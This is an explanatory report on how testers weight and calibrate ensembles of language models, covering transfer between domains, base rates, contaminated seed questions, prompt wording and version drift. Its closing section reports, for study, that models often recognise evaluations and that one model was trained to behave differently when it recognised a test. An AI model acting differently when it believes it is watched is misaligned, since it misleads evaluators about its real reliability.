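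Some differences between domains may still be real. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on applied and professional subjects and 0.49 on natural science, and the margins of error did not overlap. But this was the widest gap among 33 models, so luck probably exaggerates it.

Subject labels may also be the wrong units for measuring trust. Cacioli found that models' scores on two subjects had an average correlation of 0.17, whether the subjects were in the same group or different groups. A tester therefore can't assume that seeds from chemistry are a better substitute for physics seeds than seeds from law. These scores measure only how informative the models' confidence is. Accuracy may follow subjects more closely, which would help explain why weighting models by subject gained about a point in most of Zheng and Zhang's comparisons.

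How a model reaches its answer can matter more than the topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) corrected estimates of the chance that Qwen3-8B's answers were right. On computer-security questions, the estimates between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average of 76.1% against an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other answers in that range.

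The two errors cancelled out because of the particular mix of answers. The published figures imply that about 39% of the answers came from reasoning that considered several options. If that share were 70% in another subject, and accuracy for each kind of answer stayed the same, overall accuracy at this confidence level would drop to 62%. A correction that was right in computer security would then fail, although the model behaved the same way in both subjects.

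Fedorova and colleagues grouped answers by features of the reasoning as well as by topic, which lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets compared with grouping by topic alone. Grouping by reasoning features alone also improved calibration within topics. A tester who can read the models' reasoning could use these features to choose seed questions that resemble the target questions.

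### Moving a correction to other questions

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted confidence corrections on one set of mathematics problems and applied them unchanged to another. The two sets were GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and the harder GSMHard. For both models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, confidence came from the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from the published changes.

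| Correction fitted on | Applied to | No correction | Borrowed isotonic | Borrowed temperature | Own isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.064 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.056 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 | 0.077 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 | 0.056 |
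| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 | 0.064 |

Corrections fitted on the easy set, GSM8K, helped on the hard set, GSMHard, but far less than corrections fitted on GSMHard itself. Corrections fitted on GSMHard usually made things worse on GSM8K. Llama answered 82% of the GSM8K problems correctly and 35% of the GSMHard problems. The probabilities of its answer tokens were close to 1 on both sets, so no single rule can turn the same probability into 0.82 on one and 0.35 on the other.

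Borrowing a correction from another model was riskier still. Qwen's temperature raised Llama's error on GSM8K to 0.824, which equals Llama's accuracy. Setting every confidence to zero would give the same error, so the borrowed temperature had probably pushed Llama's confidence close to zero. Near-zero confidence may also explain the apparent success on GSMHard. When a model is right only 35% of the time, it gives an error of at most 0.35, which is lower than 0.622 but would not help a user decide which answers to trust.

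All of these problems are mathematical, so the experiment tests a change in difficulty. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) covered eight kinds of task, including mathematics, reading, summarisation and code. They asked judge models for the probability that another model's answer was correct. The main experiment had eight small judges and 448 transfers from one task to another.

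| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers that made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression from one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling seems to transfer well here, but this is weak evidence that a precise correction carries over between tasks, because the judges were so overconfident that almost any rule that moves probabilities toward 0.5 would help. Their average Brier score started at 0.414. A temperature fitted on one other task lowered it to about 0.267, which is still worse than the 0.25 for always stating 0.5.

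Better judges benefited less from corrections fitted on another task. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score, where lower is better, in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose uncorrected score was 0.232, it raised the score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target task lowered it by 0.052. This comparison covers only one frontier model and 24 test questions per task, but it suggests that corrections from another task do the most harm to the models a user would most want in an ensemble.

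Similar accuracy in two domains may not mean that a correction fitted in one will work in the other. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak correlation (0.25) between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling, and chance could explain it. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09.

A model's stated probabilities can become unreliable in a new domain even when its accuracy does not change. For example, a model might state a probability of 0.25 for half of its answers and 0.75 for the other half. In one domain these probabilities are exactly right. In another they are reversed, so answers given 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers given 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but every probability in the second is off by 50 percentage points. Without labels from the target domain or further assumptions, no method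 can rule out such a reversal.

Other recent tests suggest that corrections transfer better between similar kinds of question:

- *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) fitted a correction for conversations on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found that it lost little on two other sets of factual questions.
- *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that corrections for AI agents often transferred reasonably well, especially between tasks with a similar structure of reasoning.
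- *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated confidence from models' internal activity. The estimators coped reasonably well with new questions in the same domain but not consistently with a new domain.
- *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit when it moved similar estimators between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

However, trust may not carry over even between similar sets of questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used labelled questions to set a confidence threshold above which a model may answer. When it applied thresholds from one set of open factual questions to another, the system answered none of the new questions under any strategy tested. A threshold with a reliability guarantee is a stricter test than an average calibration error,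 which may explain the difference from the TriviaQA result.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) applied Platt corrections fitted on one dataset to another, using three datasets, and reports improvements for every pair. Transferred corrections sometimes even beat those fitted on the target dataset, which the paper attributes to a stronger bias in the source. According to the paper, though, the model must err in the same direction on both datasets for a correction to transfer.

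Trust measured in one domain often does not hold in another. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, which they answered with 59% accuracy on average. On science trivia and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. A correction fitted on the logic problems would lower the underconfident models' probabilities on these other questions, which were already too low. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) found much worse calibration on knowledge tied to a particular language than on general knowledge.

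### When the base rate changes

Trust measured in one domain can fail in another because the share of "yes" answers changes, and in theory this can be corrected exactly. For example, a model might be right to state 0.70 on seed questions where half the answers are "yes". If only a fifth of the answers are "yes" in the target domain, Bayes' rule lowers that 0.70 to about 0.37. This assumes that the model is still as likely to state 0.70 when the answer is "yes", and as likely to state it when the answer is "no", as it was on the seed questions.

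By Bayes' rule, the odds of "yes" are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. On the seed questions, the base-rate odds were 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the final odds were 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, so a stated 0.70 multiplied the odds by 2.33. In the target domain, the base-rate odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying them by the same factor gives 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, or a probability of 0.58/1.58 = 0.37.

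In general, if the share of positive cases changes from π to π′,

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π)).

The last two terms have the same sum for every question, −1.39 in this example. They lower 0.90 to 0.69, 0.50 to 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.10. In Platt scaling, adding this constant changes the intercept but not the slope. A new base rate may partly explain why borrowed Platt corrections did worse than borrowed temperatures in Afrin and Shihab's experiment, since a temperature has no intercept to carry over from the old domain.

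The derivation assumes that the model treats "yes" cases the same way in both domains, and "no" cases too. A model that can identify the new domain may already have lowered its probabilities to account for "yes" being rarer there. The formula would then adjust for the base rate a second time.

Afrin and Shihab tested a version of the correction that estimates the new base rate from the model's own scores, without labels. In artificial data where only the base rate changed, it lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and using the true base rate lowered it to 0.173. In real transfers between tasks, it made 49% of transfers worse and was the only method that did harm on average, raising the Brier score by 0.023 compared with no correction. The base rate in that experiment was the share of correct answers, and a task with fewer correct answers usually differs in other ways too.

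A change in the base rate can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gives every question a 0.70 probability of "yes" and another gives every question 0.30, so neither distinguishes between questions. If 70% of the seeds have the answer "yes", the models' average log scores are −0.61 and −0.95, and the first model looks clearly better. If 30% of the target answers are "yes", the scores swap. Using seeds with the same share of "yes" answers as the targets would prevent this, but a user can rarely know the targets' share exactly in advance.

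### Differences between kinds of question

Forecasting scores vary a good deal by category. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six Claude and Qwen models for probabilities on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The models got only the question, without search results. The table compares the Brier scores of two versions of Claude Opus on questions that resolved after mid-2025.

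| Category | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.001 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.003 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.006 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.011 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.040 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.127 |

Opus 4.1 did better in all six categories shown and in the three not shown, so the ranking of these two models holds across categories, but the size of the gap varies. A user who set weights using crypto questions would weight the models about equally, while one who used geopolitics questions would strongly favour Opus 4.1. However, the largest gap comes from only 34 questions, and several of them may depend on the same events.

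Other pairs of models changed order from one domain to another. Sonnet 4.5 had the best score of the six models on sports, for example, but Opus 4.1 beat it on crypto and politics.

Differences in scores between categories don't always call for different weights. Forecasters get better Brier scores in some categories because the outcomes are more lopsided. If 5% of the questions in a category resolve "yes", a forecaster who knows only that rate and always states 0.05 gets a score below 0.05. A category can also be harder for every model. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that all its models did better on politics than on economics and finance, with more than 80 questions in each. If every model's log score is lower in economics by the same amount, the softmax weights don't change.

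The weights should change when a category affects some models more than others. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found signs of this in calibration. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger errors on entertainment and technology.

*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) describes a system that flags unusual words by comparing a text with word frequencies in Wikipedia. Its "domain-specific trust coefficient" sets how much that comparison should count for each kind of text, and doesn't measure trust in a model. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin calculated it by ranking words by frequency in samples of each kind of text, measuring how far the ranks differed from those in Wikipedia, and taking one over the variance. The coefficient is 0.116 for news, about 2.3 times the 0.051 for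 computer code, with legal, social-media and biomedical text in between.

News resembles Wikipedia more than code does, so an unusual word is stronger evidence of an error in a news story than in code. The coefficient is a good example of a weight that depends on the domain, but it gives no reason to think that a model's own reliability varies by a factor of 2.3. The main benchmark tests also used a coefficient of 1 for every domain.

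### Leaving one domain out

A tester with seeds in several domains can measure directly how well trust carries over:

1. Set one domain aside.
2. Use the seeds from all the other domains to choose τ, the weights and the corrections.
3. Score the resulting ensemble on target questions from the domain set aside.
4. Score two rivals on the same questions: equal weights, and weights from that domain's own seeds.
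5. Repeat until every domain has been the one set aside.

If equal weights reach 84% accuracy, weights from a domain's own seeds reach 88% and weights from borrowed seeds reach 87%, then borrowing keeps three quarters of the gain. If weights from borrowed seeds reach only 82%, the user would do better with equal weights, as happened with global weights and synthetic specialists. The tester should run the comparison with equal numbers of seeds to measure how much relevance matters, and again with all available seeds to see whether many borrowed seeds can make up for having few relevant ones.

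The tester should also report the ranking, the gaps and the corrections separately. An ensemble might do badly in a new domain because the models' ranking changed, or because the ranking held but the corrections from the old domain made every probability worse. The user would need new weights in the first case and new corrections in the second.

If the tester measures trust without economics questions but with business ones, then tests it on economics, the result may be too optimistic for a user moving to an unrelated subject, because business and economics are similar. Leaving out both gives a stricter test. The number of domains also limits precision, because ten domains provide only ten results, however many questions each contains.

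Zheng and Zhang already have every model's answers in every subject, so they would only have to recalculate the weights to run this test. They could also fit the weights on one subject at a time and test them on each of the others. Ten subjects would give 90 pairs, enough to show whether business seeds are a good substitute for economics seeds and biology seeds a poor one.

Afrin and Shihab did something close to this for corrections. They fitted a temperature on up to 168 labelled answers from the seven other tasks. It improved the Brier score slightly less than a temperature fitted on 16 answers from the target task, and it did harm about twice as often.

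A borrowed correction made decisions worse in a test where a user accepts an answer if its corrected probability is at least 0.5 and otherwise takes a fixed penalty for declining to decide. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. A tester who plans to act on a threshold should therefore include it in the leave-one-out test, because a correction can improve the average Brier score and still push many good answers below it.

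## Whether seed questions still test what they are meant to test

A tester can score a model only on questions with known answers, and the model may have read those answers during training, a problem researchers call contamination. The model may then earn trust by remembering the answers to the seed questions, which won't help it when the target question is a forecast that nobody can check yet.

If the target questions ask for established facts, a model should get credit for remembering them. Memory is a problem when the model remembers the seed question itself and its answer, or when the target is a forecast and the seed asks about an event whose outcome the model has already read about.

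### How memorised seeds inflate a weight

Suppose an older and a newer model answer 20 yes/no seed questions about past events. The older model always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.65. The newer model gives it only 0.55 when it has not read about the outcome, so the older model deserves more weight. But the newer model's training data include some of the outcomes, and on those questions it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. The table shows the newer model's weight under Zheng and Zhang's softmax formula.

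| Outcomes remembered | Average log score | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | −0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 6 of 20 | −0.42 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 10 of 20 | −0.30 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The older model scores −0.43 throughout, so six remembered answers are enough to put the newer model ahead. On the target questions, the newer model should still get only the weight in the top row.

A leak that affects all models equally does less harm. If both models had memorized the same ten outcomes, the gap between their scores would halve. The newer model's weight at τ = 10 would be 0.30, which is too high, but the older model would still have more weight.

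Leaked seeds also distort corrections to a model's stated probabilities. Suppose a model states 0.9 on 20 seeds, remembers ten of the answers and gets six of the other ten right. It is right on 80% of the seeds, so the tester would correct its 0.9 to 0.8, although it is right on only 60% of new questions. Michael and colleagues found that models tend to be underconfident on easy questions, and remembered questions are easy, so a correction fitted on them may even raise probabilities that it should lower.

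### Douven's test with prediction-market questions

Douven measured the effect of contamination on 15 models, using yes/no questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market. The first 208 questions resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. The models' training data ended in August 2025 at the latest, so Douven built a clean subset of 94 questions by taking the 48 that resolved after 1 September 2025 and adding 46 more from the same period.

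Ten of the models run in the cloud, including frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and the other five are small enough to run on a local computer. The table gives the Brier score of each group's plain average.

| | First 208 questions | 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cloud models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five local models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Excess error of the local models | 35.8% | 8.9% |

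The gap shrank because the cloud models did worse on the clean questions, while the local models' score barely changed. Leaked outcomes would produce this pattern, since the local models' training data ended in September 2024 at the latest, before most of the outcomes.

Douven found that the 46 added questions had not caused the change, since the gap was 13.4% on the other 48 clean questions alone. This doesn't rule out that events in late 2025 were harder to predict for models with otherwise more recent knowledge. A model also has less background information about an event the further the event lies beyond its cutoff, even if no outcome has leaked.

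Results for single models also point to leaks. Eleven models had some questions that resolved before their cutoff, and all eleven were more accurate on those, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got 70% of 156 such questions right and 44% of the 52 later ones. Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro gave significantly more extreme probabilities on questions that resolved before their cutoffs, but the Claude models did not. A tester therefore can't find all the leaks by looking for probabilities close to 0 or 1.

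The rankings of the 15 models on the full and clean sets had a correlation of 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this difference is due to chance, because 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models reliably, and Douven recommends at least 200 to 300. But the two sets share 48 questions, which makes the rankings more similar than they would be on separate sets.

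Despite the leaks, the logistic regression that Douven fitted on the 160 older questions beat the plain average on the 94 clean ones, so a tester with only old questions may still gain from using them. Much of the improvement came from lower confidence, however, which makes it good evidence that the older questions revealed the models' overconfidence but weaker evidence that they showed which models to trust.

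The leaks would probably do more harm to a rule that weights models by seed score than to the regression, whose weights had almost no relation to the models' accuracy. Such a rule would favour models that ranked much lower on clean questions, such as Claude Opus 4.6. Douven didn't fit weights on clean questions for comparison, so we don't know how much harm the leaks did.

A larger test found less sign of contamination. Li and colleagues compared about 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved by the end of 2024 with about 1,500 that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards. The Claude models scored slightly better on the later questions. Based on the cutoffs Li and colleagues list, three of the four Claude models may also have seen some of the later outcomes. But Claude Opus 4.1, whose cutoff was around March 2025, before any of the later questions resolved, also did better on them, scoring 0.183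 compared with 0.211 on the earlier set (lower is better). The two sets may differ in difficulty, which could hide contamination.

Li and colleagues found slight signs that models remembered the outcomes of the most heavily traded questions. The Claude models did at least as well on prominent events as on obscure ones in the earlier set, but did worse on prominent events in the later set. Questions about famous past events may therefore be the riskiest seeds.

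### Public benchmarks as seeds

MMLU is a convenient source of seeds because it has thousands of questions with answers in 57 subjects, but it has been online since 2020. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 of its questions, nine from each subject. For 13.8% of them, and 18.1% of those in science, technology and mathematics, the search results contained much of the question's wording together with the correct answer. Finding a question on the web doesn't prove that a model trained on it, and a search engine will miss some copies.

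They also hid one wrong answer option from six models and asked them to write it out. On average, the models reproduced it word for word on 14% of the questions. Some options are easy to guess, but that many exact matches are hard to explain unless the models remembered the test.

Rewording a question can show how much a model depends on the original text. For 100 other MMLU questions, GPT-4o wrote paraphrases and versions that described key names indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. (A breakdown by subject gives a higher starting point, and so a larger fall.) For a tester who sets weights, the differences between models matter more than the average:

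| | Original wording | Paraphrase | Indirect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |

Qwen3's accuracy was 24.5 points higher than GPT-4o's on the original questions but only 2.1 points higher on the paraphrases. Seed questions in their original wording would give Qwen3 far more weight than paraphrased ones would. The evidence is rough, because each accuracy has a standard error of four to five points and GPT-4o may have written paraphrases that suited it.

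Memorising MMLU may inflate a model's score less than memorising other tests, because a model that already knows most of the answers has less room to improve. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) deliberately trained models on test questions. For three of the models, the most intensive training raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points on MMLU but by 33 to 54 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

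Zheng and Zhang drew both their seed and target questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro. If questions from these benchmarks had leaked into the models' training data, the models would have done better on both sets, so the weights could predict performance on the targets even if they partly measured memory. A user who applied those weights to new questions might gain less.

Testers can look for leaked questions by comparing a model's confidence in the original wording with its confidence in a paraphrase. A model that is more confident in the original may have memorised it. *MMBench-Live* (2026) used this test on a regularly refreshed set of questions about images and found a smaller difference than on the older set it updates. The method gives only a relative measure, since a paraphrase can be clearer or more confusing than the original.

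### Where to find fresh seeds

One option is to write private questions. *MMLU-CF* (2024), a closed counterpart to MMLU, rephrases questions, shuffles the options and sometimes replaces one with "None of the other choices". These changes lowered GPT-4o's score more on the original MMLU than on MMLU-CF, which suggests that the original had leaked more.

Private questions cost money to write and check, and outsiders can't inspect the answer key. Each test of a cloud model also makes the questions less private, because it sends them to the company that runs the model. If a private question is about a well-known fact, a model can still answer it by recalling the fact, even if it has never seen the question.

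Forecasting questions avoid the problem if the models answer before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench collects such questions continuously. As Epoch AI explains, some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the system generates others from databases of conflicts, economic statistics and share prices.

The drawback is that the tester has to wait for the events, and early results can mislead. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. By April, after more questions had resolved, only one was still ahead. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the comparison, but weights based on the March scores could have misled in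 the same way.

Even a full season of questions may not be enough to rank good forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Testers can shorten the wait by using events that happened after a model's cutoff but before the test. Claude Opus 4.1 came out about five months after its cutoff, so testers had about five months of events to draw seeds from at release. This works only if the model can't search the web. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a leak rate of 1.65% of search results in the retrospective test of Bridgewater's forecasting system. If a model read 50 results per question and leaks fell at random, more than half of the questions would have at least one. Real leaks probably cluster on fewer questions, but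 even a low rate per search result can spoil many seeds.

Forecasting questions also cover a narrow range of subjects. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a complaint that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasting skill carries over to other types of question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A user with that sort of target question can't assume ordinary forecasting questions are suitable seeds.

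A further problem with market questions on ForecastBench is that forecasters receive the current market price, so a model could score well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions scored worse than the price, and that none reliably beat it. A tester whose target question has no market should therefore leave the price out of the seeds.

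Newly measured quantities are a third source. A tester can ask for next month's unemployment rate or calculate an unpublished figure from raw survey data, as Hobor and colleagues did for their questions about personality and health. These questions are easy to produce in bulk, and a published figure settles them. But they work only for subjects that are measured regularly, and a model can often do well by repeating the last known value. The calculation also has to be new. Michael and colleagues based their lifespan questions on public US life tables, which models may have seen in training.

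### How the request for confidence changes the result

Even with fresh seed questions, a tester can get the wrong weights by asking for confidence one way on the seeds and another way on the targets. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each model's answer fixed, changed only the text before it, and measured the answer's token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked the model for a guess and a probability.

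The prompt changed the ranking of the answers by token probability as well as the level of those probabilities. A right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction, and the position of the answer made little difference.

A correction fitted under one prompt failed under the other for every model and question set. With isotonic regression, corrections used with the same prompt they were fitted under gave Brier scores of 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the original prompt. Swapping the corrections raised both scores to about 0.32, which is worse than always stating a probability of 0.5.

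The prompt mattered less for multiple-choice questions, where the models saw the options and answered with a letter. For four of the five models, it had little effect on how token probabilities compared with stated confidence. All five models were open, so closed ones may behave differently.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave the models correct answers to trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On average, the models were 11 points more confident in the dataset's standard form of the answer than in another accepted form.

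Changing how a model is asked for its confidence may have a smaller effect. When *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) asked for confidence as a percentage, the results for four of five models moved by less than 0.10, and all five stayed overconfident. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models reported more consistent confidence when the request was reworded. But a shift of just under 0.10 could turn a calibrated 0.8 into nearly 0.9, so testers still have reason to keep the wording fixed.

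A different prompt can also change the answer. On a version of MMLU in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that a prompt asking for confidence and one used to read token probabilities led to the same answer on only 73% of questions. Stated confidence was much worse calibrated than token probabilities in those languages, but the two were about equally well calibrated in English.

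A model should answer the seed and target questions with the same prompt, language, answer format, sampling settings and amount of reasoning. If it can search the web for the targets, it should also be able to for the seeds, as long as the answers aren't yet online. Some forecasting systems add a lot to the underlying model. For example, one system combines several models and uses another to analyse their reasoning. It has likely matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A seed score for just one of its models would be a poor guide to the whole system's accuracy.

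### When a model changes

The weight given to one version of a model may not suit the next version. On the later questions in the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1's, a small difference but larger than chance would readily explain. There was no statistically significant difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5.

Models can also change without a new name. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's behaviour drifts over time even when its API name stays the same. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that updates may alter the quality of the answers and their calibration, and limits its conclusions to the versions and dates it recorded. Testers should record the version and date of each test, and use a dated version where the company offers one.

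New versions of a model usually have later training cutoffs, so their training data may include the answers to seed questions that the old version had not seen. Suppose a tester uses events from March 2026 to score a model whose training data end in January. If the next version's data run to June, it may do better on the same questions just because it has read the outcomes. To compare the two fairly, the tester needs questions that resolved after June. The tester can still use old seeds that resemble the target questions to check for a sudden loss of ability, but a higher score on them is weak evidence of improvement.

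The tester should measure trust again after any change of model version, prompt, sampling settings or tools. If the model's provider doesn't announce its changes, the tester can detect a large shift by asking a small set of fresh seed questions at regular intervals. A new subject may also require new seed questions, even when the model stays the same.

### When a model recognises a test

Recent models often recognise evaluations. According to an Anthropic system card cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, its seed scores could overstate how well it does on real questions.

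No study appears to have measured whether this recognition changes the probabilities that models state on seed questions. The closest evidence is *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-OSS-20B on the same tasks in exam-like and everyday wording. The exam-like wording made the model reason at greater length and ignore requests for a bare answer more often, but didn't consistently improve accuracy. In a separate comparison, praise for caution led to fewer confident errors than praise for competence.

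Those results come from one model and measure the effect of wording, which may differ from the effect of recognising a test. The broader evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test.

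A tester can reduce the risk by mixing seeds and targets in random order, wording them the same way, and not mentioning a test. This is easy with forecasting questions because neither the seeds nor the targets have answers yet, so nothing in the questions needs to distinguish them.
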